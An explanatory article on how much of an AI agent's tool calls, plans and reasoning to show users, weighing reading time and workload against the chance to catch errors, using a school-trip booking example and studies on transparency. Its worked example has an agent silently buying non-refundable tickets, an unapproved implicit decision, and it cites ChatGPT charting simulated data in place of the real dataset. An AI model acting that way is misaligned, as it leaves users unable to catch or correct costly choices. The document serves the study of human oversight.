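# How much of a tool-using AI agent's tool choices and reasoning to show its users

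## What an agent can show its users, and what showing it costs

A tool-using AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps for a person. A large language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses the steps. Such agents search the web, edit files, buy things and send messages. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can change things outside the conversation, such as a bank balance or a folder of files, often faster than anyone could follow. Its makers therefore have to decide how much of its work to show the user. More detail gives the user more chances to notice a mistake but takes more time and attention to read.

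### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so to run anything it has to write a request to an outside program. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes each request in its developer documentation as a round trip: the model sends the request, the surrounding software does the work and returns the result, and the model continues. A *tool call* is one such request together with its exact inputs, which programmers call arguments.

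*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the text so far and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Bigger jobs take longer, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

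An agent's software keeps a record as it runs. In Codex, one entry holds the tool's name and arguments, such as a command to print a file and the folder to run it in, and another holds the output. A third holds a summary of the model's *reasoning text*, the words it writes while working out what to do, and an encrypted version of that text that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A *trace* is the part of this record that the user can see. Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a developer pass on only the final result, an update at each turn, or the text live as the model produces it. Apart from the full reasoning text, most of the record is already available to show, so technical limits seldom determine what to show.

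### What a user could see, and when

In an invented example, a teacher asks an agent to book a day at the science museum for 30 pupils and 4 adults on Friday 11 June, hire a coach, keep the total to £750 and draft the letter to parents. Standard tickets cost £288 and the cheapest coach costs £395, for a total of £683. Flexible tickets, which the museum will refund, cost £356 and would bring the total to £751. The agent buys the standard tickets. The teacher never mentioned refunds, so choosing these tickets is an *implicit decision*, a choice the instructions left open.

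| What the agent can show | In the school trip | Earliest useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Check prices, buy tickets, hire a coach, draft a letter | Before the run |
| Tool name | Ticket purchase | Before the call |
| Arguments | 30 pupils, 4 adults, 10:30 entry, standard fare | Before the call |
| Result | £288 charged, no refunds | After the call |
| Reason | Standard fare keeps the total under £750 | Before the call |
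| Alternative not taken | Refundable tickets, total £751 | Before the call |
| Uncertainty | The coach firm may not be able to park at the museum | Whenever it arises |

Most of these rows also appear in a longer catalogue by Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*. They reviewed eleven agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and then watched 20 people use a mock agent that a researcher operated behind the scenes. Their catalogue separates a description of what the agent is doing from an account of why, and the two come from different sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, lists four things to record about a tool call: the tool, the arguments, the output, and how the output affected later steps. Software can log the first three exactly as they happened, but it has to reconstruct the fourth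 or take it from the model's own account.

Timing matters as much as content. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, sorts what an agent should convey by phase: before acting, what it can do and is about to do; while acting, what it is doing; and at the end, whether it reached the goal and what else it changed. A *plan preview*, a list of the steps the agent intends to take, lets the teacher change the plan before any money is spent. An *approval request*, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to allow or refuse one action, still lets the teacher stop the purchase. If the same facts appear only in a summary afterwards, it is too late to get the £288 back.

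### One run at four lengths

The shortest useful display of the trip is a status line:

> Booking the museum trip: tickets bought, coach reserved, letter to parents drafted.

That is 12 words. A step list takes 60:

> 1. Checked opening times and group prices at the science museum.
> 2. Compared standard and flexible tickets.
> 3. Got quotes from three coach firms.
> 4. Bought 34 standard tickets for 10:30, £288.
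> 5. Reserved the cheapest coach, 49 seats, £395.
> 6. Drafted a letter asking parents for consent and packed lunches.
> 7. Saved the letter, tickets and coach booking in the class folder for you to check.

Behind each step is a tool call. The fourth might look like this:

```
buy_tickets(venue="Science Museum", date="11 June", entry="10:30",
            pupils=30, adults=4, fare="standard", refundable=false)
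result: order confirmed, 34 tickets, £288.00 charged, no refunds or changes
```

Seven of these, with their results, come to roughly 250 words. The full reasoning text could easily reach 2,000 words, most of them about opening hours and coach sizes. It would include, somewhere in the middle, a passage such as "Flexible is £356, plus £395 for the coach, which makes £751. That is £1 over, so I'll take standard."

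How long would all this take to read? Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. Rounding the average to 240 gives these times:

| Display | Words | At 240 words a minute | At 175 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
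| Status line | 12 | 3 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Step list | 60 | 15 seconds | 21 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Tool calls with arguments | 250 | 1 minute 3 seconds | 1 minute 26 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Full reasoning text | 2,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 11 minutes 26 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

These are probably underestimates for anyone who reads every word. Brysbaert's figures are for ordinary prose, and traces are harder to read (some users call them illegible). The estimates also leave out the time it takes to decide anything. The school trip is a small job, too. At 35 words a call, a run of 200 tool calls would come to 7,000 words, or 29 minutes of reading.

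The refund problem is a useful test of the four displays, since most teachers would surely have paid the extra pound for refundable tickets. The status line doesn't mention the problem. The step list includes the word "standard", which helps only readers who know what the museum means by it. The tool calls show plainly that the tickets are non-refundable, but among dozens of other facts. Only the reasoning text includes the £1 comparison, in about twenty of its 2,000 words. A note such as "Tickets are non-refundable. Refundable ones would have gone £1 over your budget" is no longer than the status line and takes the same three seconds to read. The hard part is getting the software to pick out that decision from all the others.

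### What the display is for

People who ask for transparency do not all want the same thing. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who both build and use systems of several cooperating agents. Some wanted users to know what a system cannot do. Others wanted developers to see the inner workings so that they could find bugs, and one thought that end users were better served by summaries that build trust. The sample is too small and narrow to establish how common each view is.

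Showing an agent's work can serve perhaps four purposes for an ordinary user. It can reassure them that the work is going as asked, help them catch errors, let them change the plan while there is still time, and teach them what the agent can do. Bansal and colleagues give an example of the last. They asked ChatGPT to chart some features from a public dataset about leaves, and it charted simulated data because its code-running tool had no internet access. A user who sees this in the trace learns about a limitation that will matter the next time they use the product.

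A display can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another group of 25 also saw the model's raw reasoning text. The reasoning reassured participants, who accepted 76% of the right answers when they saw it, against 61% in the other group. But it did not help them catch errors, since wrong answers that participants accepted made up about 27% of all answers in both groups. These participants could not check the answers themselves, whereas a teacher can check a ticket price, so the result applies most directly to matters beyond the user's own knowledge.

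*PaperTrail* (2026) reports roughly the opposite for an interface that answers questions about research papers and ties each claim to its evidence. Participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with a plain one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. One explanation the paper offers is that learning the new interface took effort away from the writing task. The study had 26 participants, so it could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

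### Mental workload and the three kinds of load

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) adopts a definition of *mental workload* as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. By this definition, reading the same list of steps is a heavier workload for a teacher supervising a playground than for one with a free afternoon.

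Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, starts from the fact that working memory can handle only a few new items at a time, while familiar material hardly strains it. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish three kinds of load according to their source.

*Intrinsic load* depends on how complex the material is and what the person already knows. To judge the museum purchase, the teacher has to consider a fare, a headcount, a refund rule and a budget together. A school secretary who books trips every month may immediately read "standard fare" as "no refunds" and have one less thing to think about.

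*Extraneous load* comes from the way the material is presented. In the trace of the school trip, the budget is in the request at the top and the refund rule is in the fourth tool call, so the reader has to remember the budget until they reach the rule. Brackets and quotation marks add to this load. A designer can remove this kind of load without changing the task.

*Germane load* is the working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic difficulty of the task. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues counted it as a third load, added to the other two. They have since dropped that view, because if germane load simply replaced extraneous load, a clearer presentation would leave the total unchanged, but many experiments found that the total fell. They now treat germane load as a shift of effort from the presentation to the task.

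The theory is about students, and a teacher checking a purchase is judging more than learning, so applying it here is partly an analogy. Designers can still use it to ask whether reading an added line helps the user make the decision or only helps them make sense of the display.

### How researchers measure the cost

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at the American space agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s and which NASA calls the gold standard for subjective workload. People fill it in after a task. According to the manual from NASA, they mark six scales, each of which yields a number from 0 to 100:

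- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering or searching did the task require?
- Physical demand: how much physical activity did it require?
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure did they feel?
- Performance: how successful do they think they were?
- Effort: how hard did they have to work?
- Frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged did they feel?

The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a low number is good. According to the manual, this has confused some people. Participants then choose, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each scale's rating times its weight, divided by 15.

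Suppose the teacher reads all 2,000 words of reasoning text and gives ratings of 70 for mental demand (weight 5), 5 for physical demand (weight 0), 40 for temporal demand (weight 2), 30 for performance (weight 3), 60 for effort (weight 4) and 50 for frustration (weight 1). The score is (350 + 0 + 80 + 90 + 240 + 50) / 15 = 54. This score is useful mainly for comparison with the same teacher's score for the step list. Comparing the separate ratings also helps, because a display that raises mental demand and lowers frustration can leave the total unchanged.

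Decision time, which is how long a person takes to answer after seeing the display, is simpler to collect but harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports almost no correlation between how long people took and how often they were right (r = 0.099). Among those who worked from a model's explanation, the correlation was −0.539, so slower people tended to do worse.

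To measure accuracy, researchers include known errors and count what people accept and reject. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Reasoning text lowered this share from 47.3% to 41.9%, but only because people accepted more right answers. The number of wrong answers they accepted stayed the same, so the drop doesn't show that reasoning text reduced overreliance.

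*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. In the 2023 truthfulness experiment, researchers converted people's stated confidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged it separately for right and wrong judgments. Well-calibrated people would have a high average when right and a low one when wrong. People with evidence or explanations to consult generally averaged above 0.6 in both cases. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A long trace may therefore take the reader eight minutes and leave them more confident in a wrong answer.

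Extra effort isn't always bad. Sanneman and colleagues list studies in which added transparency lowered workload, because people could find critical information more easily, and others in which it raised workload or made little difference. If the teacher reads the note about refunds and spends half a minute weighing £1 against the risk of losing £288, decision time goes up, and the mental demand rating probably does too. This is germane load, and the teacher benefits from it. Overload begins when the demand exceeds the person's remaining capacity, and it shows up as missed errors or worse performance on other work. Bansal and colleagues imagine a user whose agent manages the user's social media accounts and sends a notification about every draft, schedule change and trend. The user misses one notification among dozens, which says that the agent has moved a post to the same time as a sensitive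 industry event, and the post goes out.

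## Finding out what users want to see

A designer needs to know which parts of an agent's work the teacher booking the museum trip would look at, and when. Asking the teacher whether the agent should show its work wouldn't help much, because the answer would almost certainly be yes. Researchers have tried to find out what users would look at by interviewing people, surveying them, watching them use simulated agents and collecting data on how they use real ones. Each method misses different things, and some of the apparent disagreement about what users want comes from the method.

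### What each method can get wrong

In an interview, people can explain their reasons, and the researcher can press them on a vague answer. But interviews are slow, so samples are small, and people tend to describe what they think they usually do. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this last problem by asking people to describe their two or three most recent waits for an agent instead of a typical one.

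A survey reaches more people, but someone who takes a second to tick a box for transparency may not spend minutes reading a trace. Answers are even less reliable when the product is hypothetical. Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*, ran hour-long focus groups with 27 people who work with research data, and asked how they would look for datasets with the help of a language model. Participants worried about bias and unreliable results, and the paper concludes that transparency could overcome these barriers. That may be true, but the groups only discussed such a tool, so the study can't show whether anyone would open the explanations they asked for.

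Researchers can use a simulated agent to give people something to react to. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants give instructions to an apparent AI while a hidden person does the work. This lets the researchers stage the same mistake for everyone, which is hard to arrange with a real model. However, participants probably pay the agent more attention than they would on a busy afternoon, because they have come to the session to look at it.

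Usage data, such as how often people open a trace or approve a request, come from real work but don't reveal why people act as they do. If hardly anyone opens a trace, they may not care about it, or they may have opened it once and couldn't follow it. Votes on which agent people prefer have a similar problem. *Computer Agent Arena* gathered 2,201 votes on 12 agents and found that correctness had the largest effect on people's preferences. The agent's interaction with the user and its ability to correct itself also mattered, even between agents that completed a similar number of tasks. A company could therefore gain many votes by fixing errors without learning anything about its trace.

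### Twenty users and a hidden researcher

The fullest account of what users want from an agent comes from the Apple and Carnegie Mellon University team that compiled the catalogue of things an agent can show. Liang and colleagues describe the method, and a companion paper, *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), reports what people said as they worked.

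The team started with agents that companies and researchers had announced in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use tool. They watched the demonstration videos and used each available agent for 30 minutes. (The number of agents is eleven in one paper and nine in the other because two agents ran on two platforms each.) Eight designers, engineers and researchers then criticised the draft catalogue in interviews of up to an hour. The final version has 21 design considerations in four groups: the user's request, the explanation of what the agent is doing, the user's control over the agent, and the user's understanding of what the agent can do.

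Next came the Wizard-of-Oz sessions with 20 users. Each typed instructions into a chat window and watched a cursor carry them out on a real website, with a button to interrupt. Half of the participants booked a holiday home and half shopped for Apple products, and the tasks included staged trouble:

| Situation | Holiday home | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Find a trip to Springfield (there are several) | Learn about Apple TV (several products share the name) |
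| Agent succeeds | Find a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog | Find a yellow iPad with the least storage |
| Agent gets stuck | Show only waterfront homes under $500 a night | Compare it with an iPad mini in the same yellow |
| Agent chooses wrongly | Picks the wrong dates | Picks the wrong warranty |
| Costly or sensitive step | Pay for the reservation | Contact customer service |

For routine actions, participants wanted the agent's activity to stay visible on the screen, but generally agreed they wouldn't follow it in detail. One pointed out that if they did, the agent would save them little time or energy. They wanted to see progress, know whether a step had succeeded, and get a short summary at the end. One wanted an option to turn off interim reports. Another preferred what designers call *details on demand*, where the screen shows a few top-level steps by default and users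 can open them to see more. A third saw no need to be told that the agent was clicking the only button on the page.

Participants disagreed about how the agent should handle ambiguous requests. Some were happy for it to guess if a wrong guess would make little difference, or if it could work out the answer from something like the user's calendar. Others wanted it to stop and ask, especially when they were browsing without a fixed goal. One of these worried about landing on the wrong product and never learning that the right one existed. Participants also disagreed about whether the agent should ask before it starts, while it presents its plan, or on the page where the options appear. They agreed more about what the agent should show once it has made an implicit decision. They wanted to see the reasoning behind such decisions and to be told about any departure from a plan they had already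 accepted.

Participants consistently wanted the agent to get explicit permission before doing anything irreversible. One gave the example of a purchase that the buyer can't cancel, like the teacher's museum tickets. Another wanted the agent to log in and enter the payment details without comment, then stop just before the final click. One participant expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked a few times, but to hesitate over larger sums. Their concerns weren't only about money, and one found it "a bit scary" when the agent was about to start a call with customer service. Participants thought the agent should hand control back at such steps even if the user is away.

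The study has limits as a guide for designers. All 20 participants worked for the same company, all had some earlier exposure to agents, and 14 were engineers. The paper gives no counts for most of these views and does not recommend particular designs. Participants talked about leaving an agent to run in the background, but in the study they sat and watched it, so what they said about routine work was mostly a prediction about themselves. Their reactions to the payment and the customer-service call are better evidence, because they watched those steps happen.

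### The catch-22 in asking early adopters

People who have worked with agents for longer may have a better idea of what they need. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 builders of multi-agent systems, one of whom described the catch-22 in the paper's title: a business has to be able to see what such a system is doing to rely on it, but people still deciding whether to adopt one would first say "prove it", because they care first about whether it works.

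Another interviewee had noticed that developers rarely think about transparency until something goes wrong. Then they want to know what information the agent fetched and why, how it picked a tool and why, and how the agents interacted, in order. The teacher would probably follow the same pattern. On the day of the booking, "tickets bought" is enough, but if the trip falls through a week later, the teacher will want to know which fare the agent chose and what else was on offer.

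What users say they want to see depends on when a researcher asks them. People who have never had an agent fail will probably underestimate how much they will want to see when one does, and people interviewed just after a failure may overestimate how much they would look at on an ordinary day.

Even these builders didn't want to read everything. One complained that the agents "talk a lot" and produce so much information that it is hard to keep track of what is going on, and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part of the conversation. Eight of the 13 had technical jobs, so what some of them said about ordinary users' needs is best treated as informed guesswork.

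### What 109 people said about hidden instructions

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, which are related to traces but not quite the same. A *system prompt* is the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. It can cover the model's tone, its safety rules and the tools it may use, and most companies keep it hidden. The researchers showed respondents excerpts from real system prompts and asked whether they wanted to see such instructions, when, and in what form.

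About 68% of respondents definitely wanted some transparency, 21% wanted it in certain situations and 11% wanted none. On average, they ticked 5.14 of the ten reasons offered for wanting to see system prompts, and only 1.64 reasons against. More than half saw no personal reason to keep the prompts hidden from them. The rest most often chose too much information and impracticality as their reasons. Most respondents wanted to see the prompts despite recognising wider objections: 72.5% accepted that publishing them could create security risks, and 57% that it could help people misuse the system.

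Designers can perhaps learn the most from the people who wanted transparency only sometimes. One would want to see the instructions when the AI gives legal, medical or financial guidance. Another thought transparency was usually unnecessary for routine or low-risk exchanges. A third got curious when the AI refused an innocent request. These conditions are close to those the Apple participants named, although the two groups were thinking about quite different displays.

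Overall, respondents most often preferred to see the full text (27.0%), just ahead of a summary (22.8%), but their preference depended on where it would appear. For a settings page, 47.2% chose the full text, while for the start of a new chat, 39.3% chose a summary. People seem to want the full text where they would go looking for it, and something short where the full text would get in their way. When respondents picked particular topics to see, safety and compliance came first at 20.5%, with response quality close behind, and instructions about operation, which include the available tools, came last at 7.6%. This hints that people care more about an agent's limits and the quality of its work than about how it operates, but that last topic covers which tools an agent has, not what it did with them.

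Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that their survey measured stated preferences, not behaviour, and that their English-speaking sample may not represent people elsewhere. Respondents could choose the full text of a system prompt without having to read it. The official Anthropic system prompts that the researchers collected averaged 11,714 characters, which is about 2,000 words or eight minutes of reading. Anyone who expects a system prompt to be too much information should expect this even more of traces, because every run produces a new trace, while a system prompt stays the same until the company changes it.

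### What people do while an agent works

The interviews by Pu and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, are a better guide to users' behaviour. Their 12 interviewees worked as engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company and used agents daily. Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Sometimes this helped, as when one saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. More often it felt like wasted time, because most found the traces illegible. One interviewee couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing at all and had settled for "I basically trust it". Another watched for the agent to finish but kept missing it.

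Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. At least nine must therefore have both watched and switched to other work, so the interviewees don't divide neatly into people who watch and people who leave. Deciding whether to stay was hard partly because nobody could tell how long a run would take. One interviewee said it might be five seconds or an hour.

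What users say they want should count here as well as what they do. The Apple participants expected not to monitor an agent closely, yet most of these daily users often watch one. The daily users described the experience as unproductive, so their watching probably doesn't mean they want a live trace. More likely, they know agents make mistakes and have no better way of catching them in time. Their only choice was between an illegible trace and no information at all.

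The interviews are still self-reports. The same paper includes logs from a later experiment with 16 people, which tested a side panel called Sidecar that picks out an agent's decisions during a run. Without the panel, participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs, even though the median wait was 76 seconds. Some may have stayed longer than usual because they knew that researchers were observing them. A record of browser tabs would also count time on a phone as time spent with the agent, and one participant picked up a phone while keeping the agent's tab open to keep an eye on it.

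### When Claude Code hid the file names

In February 2026, some programmers objected to a change in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. An update had replaced the names of the files it was reading with a count, such as "Read 3 files". On the forum Hacker News, one programmer wrote that seeing the names had often let them interrupt early and supply missing context, which saved thousands of tokens, the units in which language models process text. In the comments on The Register's report *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (2026), another user explained that the point of seeing the names was to catch the agent before it made a mess, for example when it misunderstood a request and started to read an entire codebase.

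Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code and posts as bcherny, replied on Hacker News that Anthropic wanted defaults that suit most users and a product that everyone else can customise. The company changed the tool's "verbose mode", a setting for more detailed output, to show the file names again, and moved the further detail behind a keyboard shortcut. The programmer who had missed the names still thought verbose mode was the wrong solution and wanted to configure the display.

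Forum threads attract people with complaints, so this one can't show how many users minded. The programmer who wanted the names back supposed they were in a minority. The thread is more informative about what these users missed. A file name is short, appears while there is still time to act, and lets a programmer who knows the project tell at a glance whether the file is the wrong one.

### Access, stepping in and reading

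Most of this evidence fits the idea that people care more about being able to check an agent's work and step in than about reading all of it. This explains why survey respondents would put the full text on a settings page and a summary in the chat, and why builders with access to complete logs ask for a way to navigate them. It also fits the Apple participants, who wouldn't follow every click but insisted on approving a purchase.

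However, people want to see some things without having to ask, although these tend to be short or to concern a task where the details matter. The programmers who complained about Claude Code already had a way to get the file names back, but it didn't satisfy them because they wanted a small amount of information in view all the time. Some of the Apple participants thought that an agent should always show its plan so they could check that it had understood them. One wanted a very detailed account when automating an exact sequence of steps.

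A second difficulty is that people may skip traces because the traces are bad. Most of the daily users found them illegible, and none of these studies compared a readable trace with an unreadable one of the same length. Better writing might lead people to read more, though it is hard to believe they would read everything when so many want to get on with other work. We can't tell from these studies where they would stop. The studies also provide little evidence about people outside technology companies. All the main studies except the survey recruited their participants from a large technology company, and the survey wasn't about agents' actions.

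The most serious problem is that being able to look and step in helps only if the user knows when to. One Apple participant said that an interrupt button is not enough if nobody is watching the screen. Others wanted the agent to notify them of problems, but it can report only the problems it notices. Access may also reassure people without leading them to check anything. Another participant valued seeing the agent's actions partly because it gave a "perception" that a human was still in control. Suppose the teacher can see every tool call with one click and has a large stop button, but is taking the register when the agent reaches the museum's checkout. The agent buys the non-refundable tickets before the teacher has any reason to look.

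## Choosing how much detail to give: what automation and explanation experiments found

Experiments can test how much detail to show a teacher who is checking the agent's work, by giving people different amounts of detail about the same decision and counting their mistakes. Interviews and surveys can't settle this, because people don't know how much detail they can use until they try. Automation researchers have run these experiments mostly with simulated military and industrial systems, and have found that more detail usually helps and seldom adds to workload. Researchers who study explanations for ordinary users have more often found that detail beyond some point stops helping or does harm.

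### Three levels of transparency

Much of the automation research uses a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. An earlier theory by Mica Endsley divides it into noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned this into three levels of information that a display can give about an agent:

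- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain these predictions are.

In the school trip example, "Buying 34 standard tickets for £288" is level 1, "Flexible tickets would bring the total to £751" is level 2, and "If the trip is cancelled, the school loses £288" is level 3.

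A display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. A teacher who saw only levels 1 and 3 could stop the purchase without reading any reasoning, but wouldn't learn that the alternative is only £1 over budget.

The model is meant to help people make good decisions, so if a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust it less. Chen and colleagues therefore count a display as a success only if people more often accept the agent's correct suggestions and more often overrule its wrong ones. They also expected that more information would take more effort to read and process. They thought designers could reduce some of that effort by having the software do the calculations, such as the chance of success, and by combining the information in a single graphic.

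### Controlling several unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants played an operator sending UxVs (unmanned vehicles of any kind) on missions. For each mission, an agent offered two plans, its first choice and a backup. Each participant did eight missions at each of three levels of detail. In three of every eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander intended.

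The lowest level showed only the plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of each vehicle, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The highest level added uncertainty, by making parts of the graphic see-through and including lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the results, from which the figures for the lowest level follow by subtraction:

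| Detail shown | Accepted the first choice when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With five right plans and three wrong ones in every eight, participants made about 5.5 good decisions out of eight when they saw only the plan, 6.4 when they also saw reasons, and 6.9 when they saw the uncertainty too. Reasons helped people both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Adding the uncertainty led them to reject wrong plans much more often, but made almost no difference to how often they accepted right ones.

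Participants took no longer to decide when they had the extra detail, and neither their NASA-TLX ratings nor the objective measures of workload went up. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which better performance had come with more workload and slower responses.

The set-up favoured transparency in one respect, because participants received intelligence reports and vehicle updates before each mission and could check the agent's plan against them. Similarly, a teacher who knows that the school often has to cancel trips can see from the agent's reasons that it didn't take this into account.

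### When one more line cancels the gain

Another experiment in Bhaskara's review had a less clear result. Wright and colleagues (2016) asked participants to guide a convoy through a simulated city while answering radio messages and looking out for threats. An agent occasionally recommended a new route. One version of its message contained only the recommendation. A second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third also said how old the fog report was, such as one hour.

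People who saw the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit, and people who saw both the reason and the age did not do significantly better than those who saw only the recommendation. The age added only a few words, so reading time can hardly explain the result. Wright and colleagues thought the age had created ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report of fog is an hour old has to guess, without any help from the display, whether the fog is still there.

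Participants rated the version with the reason alone as less usable than the other two, and they trusted it less than the version with the age of the report. A company that chose a display by asking users which they liked would have rejected the one that led to the fewest wrong acceptances.

The other experiments in the review also had mixed results beyond level 2. In one, participants planning routes for a team of soldiers used more fuel when they saw both reasons and predicted outcomes than when they saw only reasons. In another, participants watching a robot that travels with a squad had better situation awareness when they saw predicted outcomes, but when they were also shown uncertainty, their scores were no longer reliably better than with less detail. Bhaskara concludes that showing reasons tended to improve performance, but adding more information did not reliably improve it further.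 Chen co-wrote at least four of the five studies, so this evidence comes largely from the group that proposed the model.

### How often workload rose

Three of those five experiments used the NASA-TLX, and none found that workload rose with transparency. In 2020 Bhaskara and two co-authors published another review of five experiments. It found a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one of the experiments.

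The most thorough review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021, and kept 17 experiments that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. Just over half were military, and the rest included driving, aviation and nuclear power. Workload rose in two of the 17, but some of the others didn't measure it and one measured it without reporting the result.

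The two exceptions were mild. In one, people looked at the display for longer when it contained more symbols, which shows that they were processing more but not that they were struggling. In the other, people supervised a robot in a maze, and the increase in workload came mainly from the NASA-TLX scale for *physical* demand. The researchers attributed this to the extra text, which participants may have experienced as physical effort. Several other experiments found lower workload with more transparency, including one in which an automated wingman told a pilot how it was about to help.

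Results varied with the participants' job. In six experiments they judged an agent's proposals, and extra detail generally helped them tell good proposals from bad ones without adding to their workload. In five they supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary, also with mostly favourable results. In the remaining six they only watched, and the benefits were unclear, partly because researchers have little performance to measure when participants have nothing to do. Answering an approval request is much like judging a proposal, while following a live trace is closer to only watching, so the favourable results apply better to approval requests than to live traces.

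Where the information appeared may have mattered too. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled, along with some more detailed screens and spoken messages. Operators reported lower workload, responded faster and noticed more deviations in the plant. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant through a cold start, and two separate displays listed its current step, its past actions and any alerts. Operators reported the same workload as without these displays, but noticed fewer deviations and did fewer checks.

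According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the operators may not have had the capacity to follow both the plant and the agent, and the separate displays may also have drawn their attention. The third experiment used a different kind of automation, so the position of the displays isn't the only possible cause. Still, designers who plan to put a trace in a side panel should take the risk of distraction seriously. A teacher reading the agent's commentary could miss the words "no refunds" on the museum's order page.

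Experiments since the review have been more favourable, if anything. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people who saw more detail used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload than those who saw a medium amount, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also reports better accuracy, faster correct decisions and lower workload. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested four levels of transparency with 34 professional ship navigators, who interpreted a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and performance, but not workload.

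### Too little and too much for ordinary users

Most research on explanations concerns people who use a product but have no special role in supervising it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two things that "more detail" can mean, soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if it describes the system accurately, and complete if it covers everything that affects the result. They gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations that varied in both.

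Completeness improved people's understanding of the system more than soundness did. It also made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading, which the researchers hadn't expected. When explanations were very unsound because they oversimplified, people found them more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. A study of 17 people is far too small to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that the shortest display is the easiest, since readers who get too little have to guess the rest.

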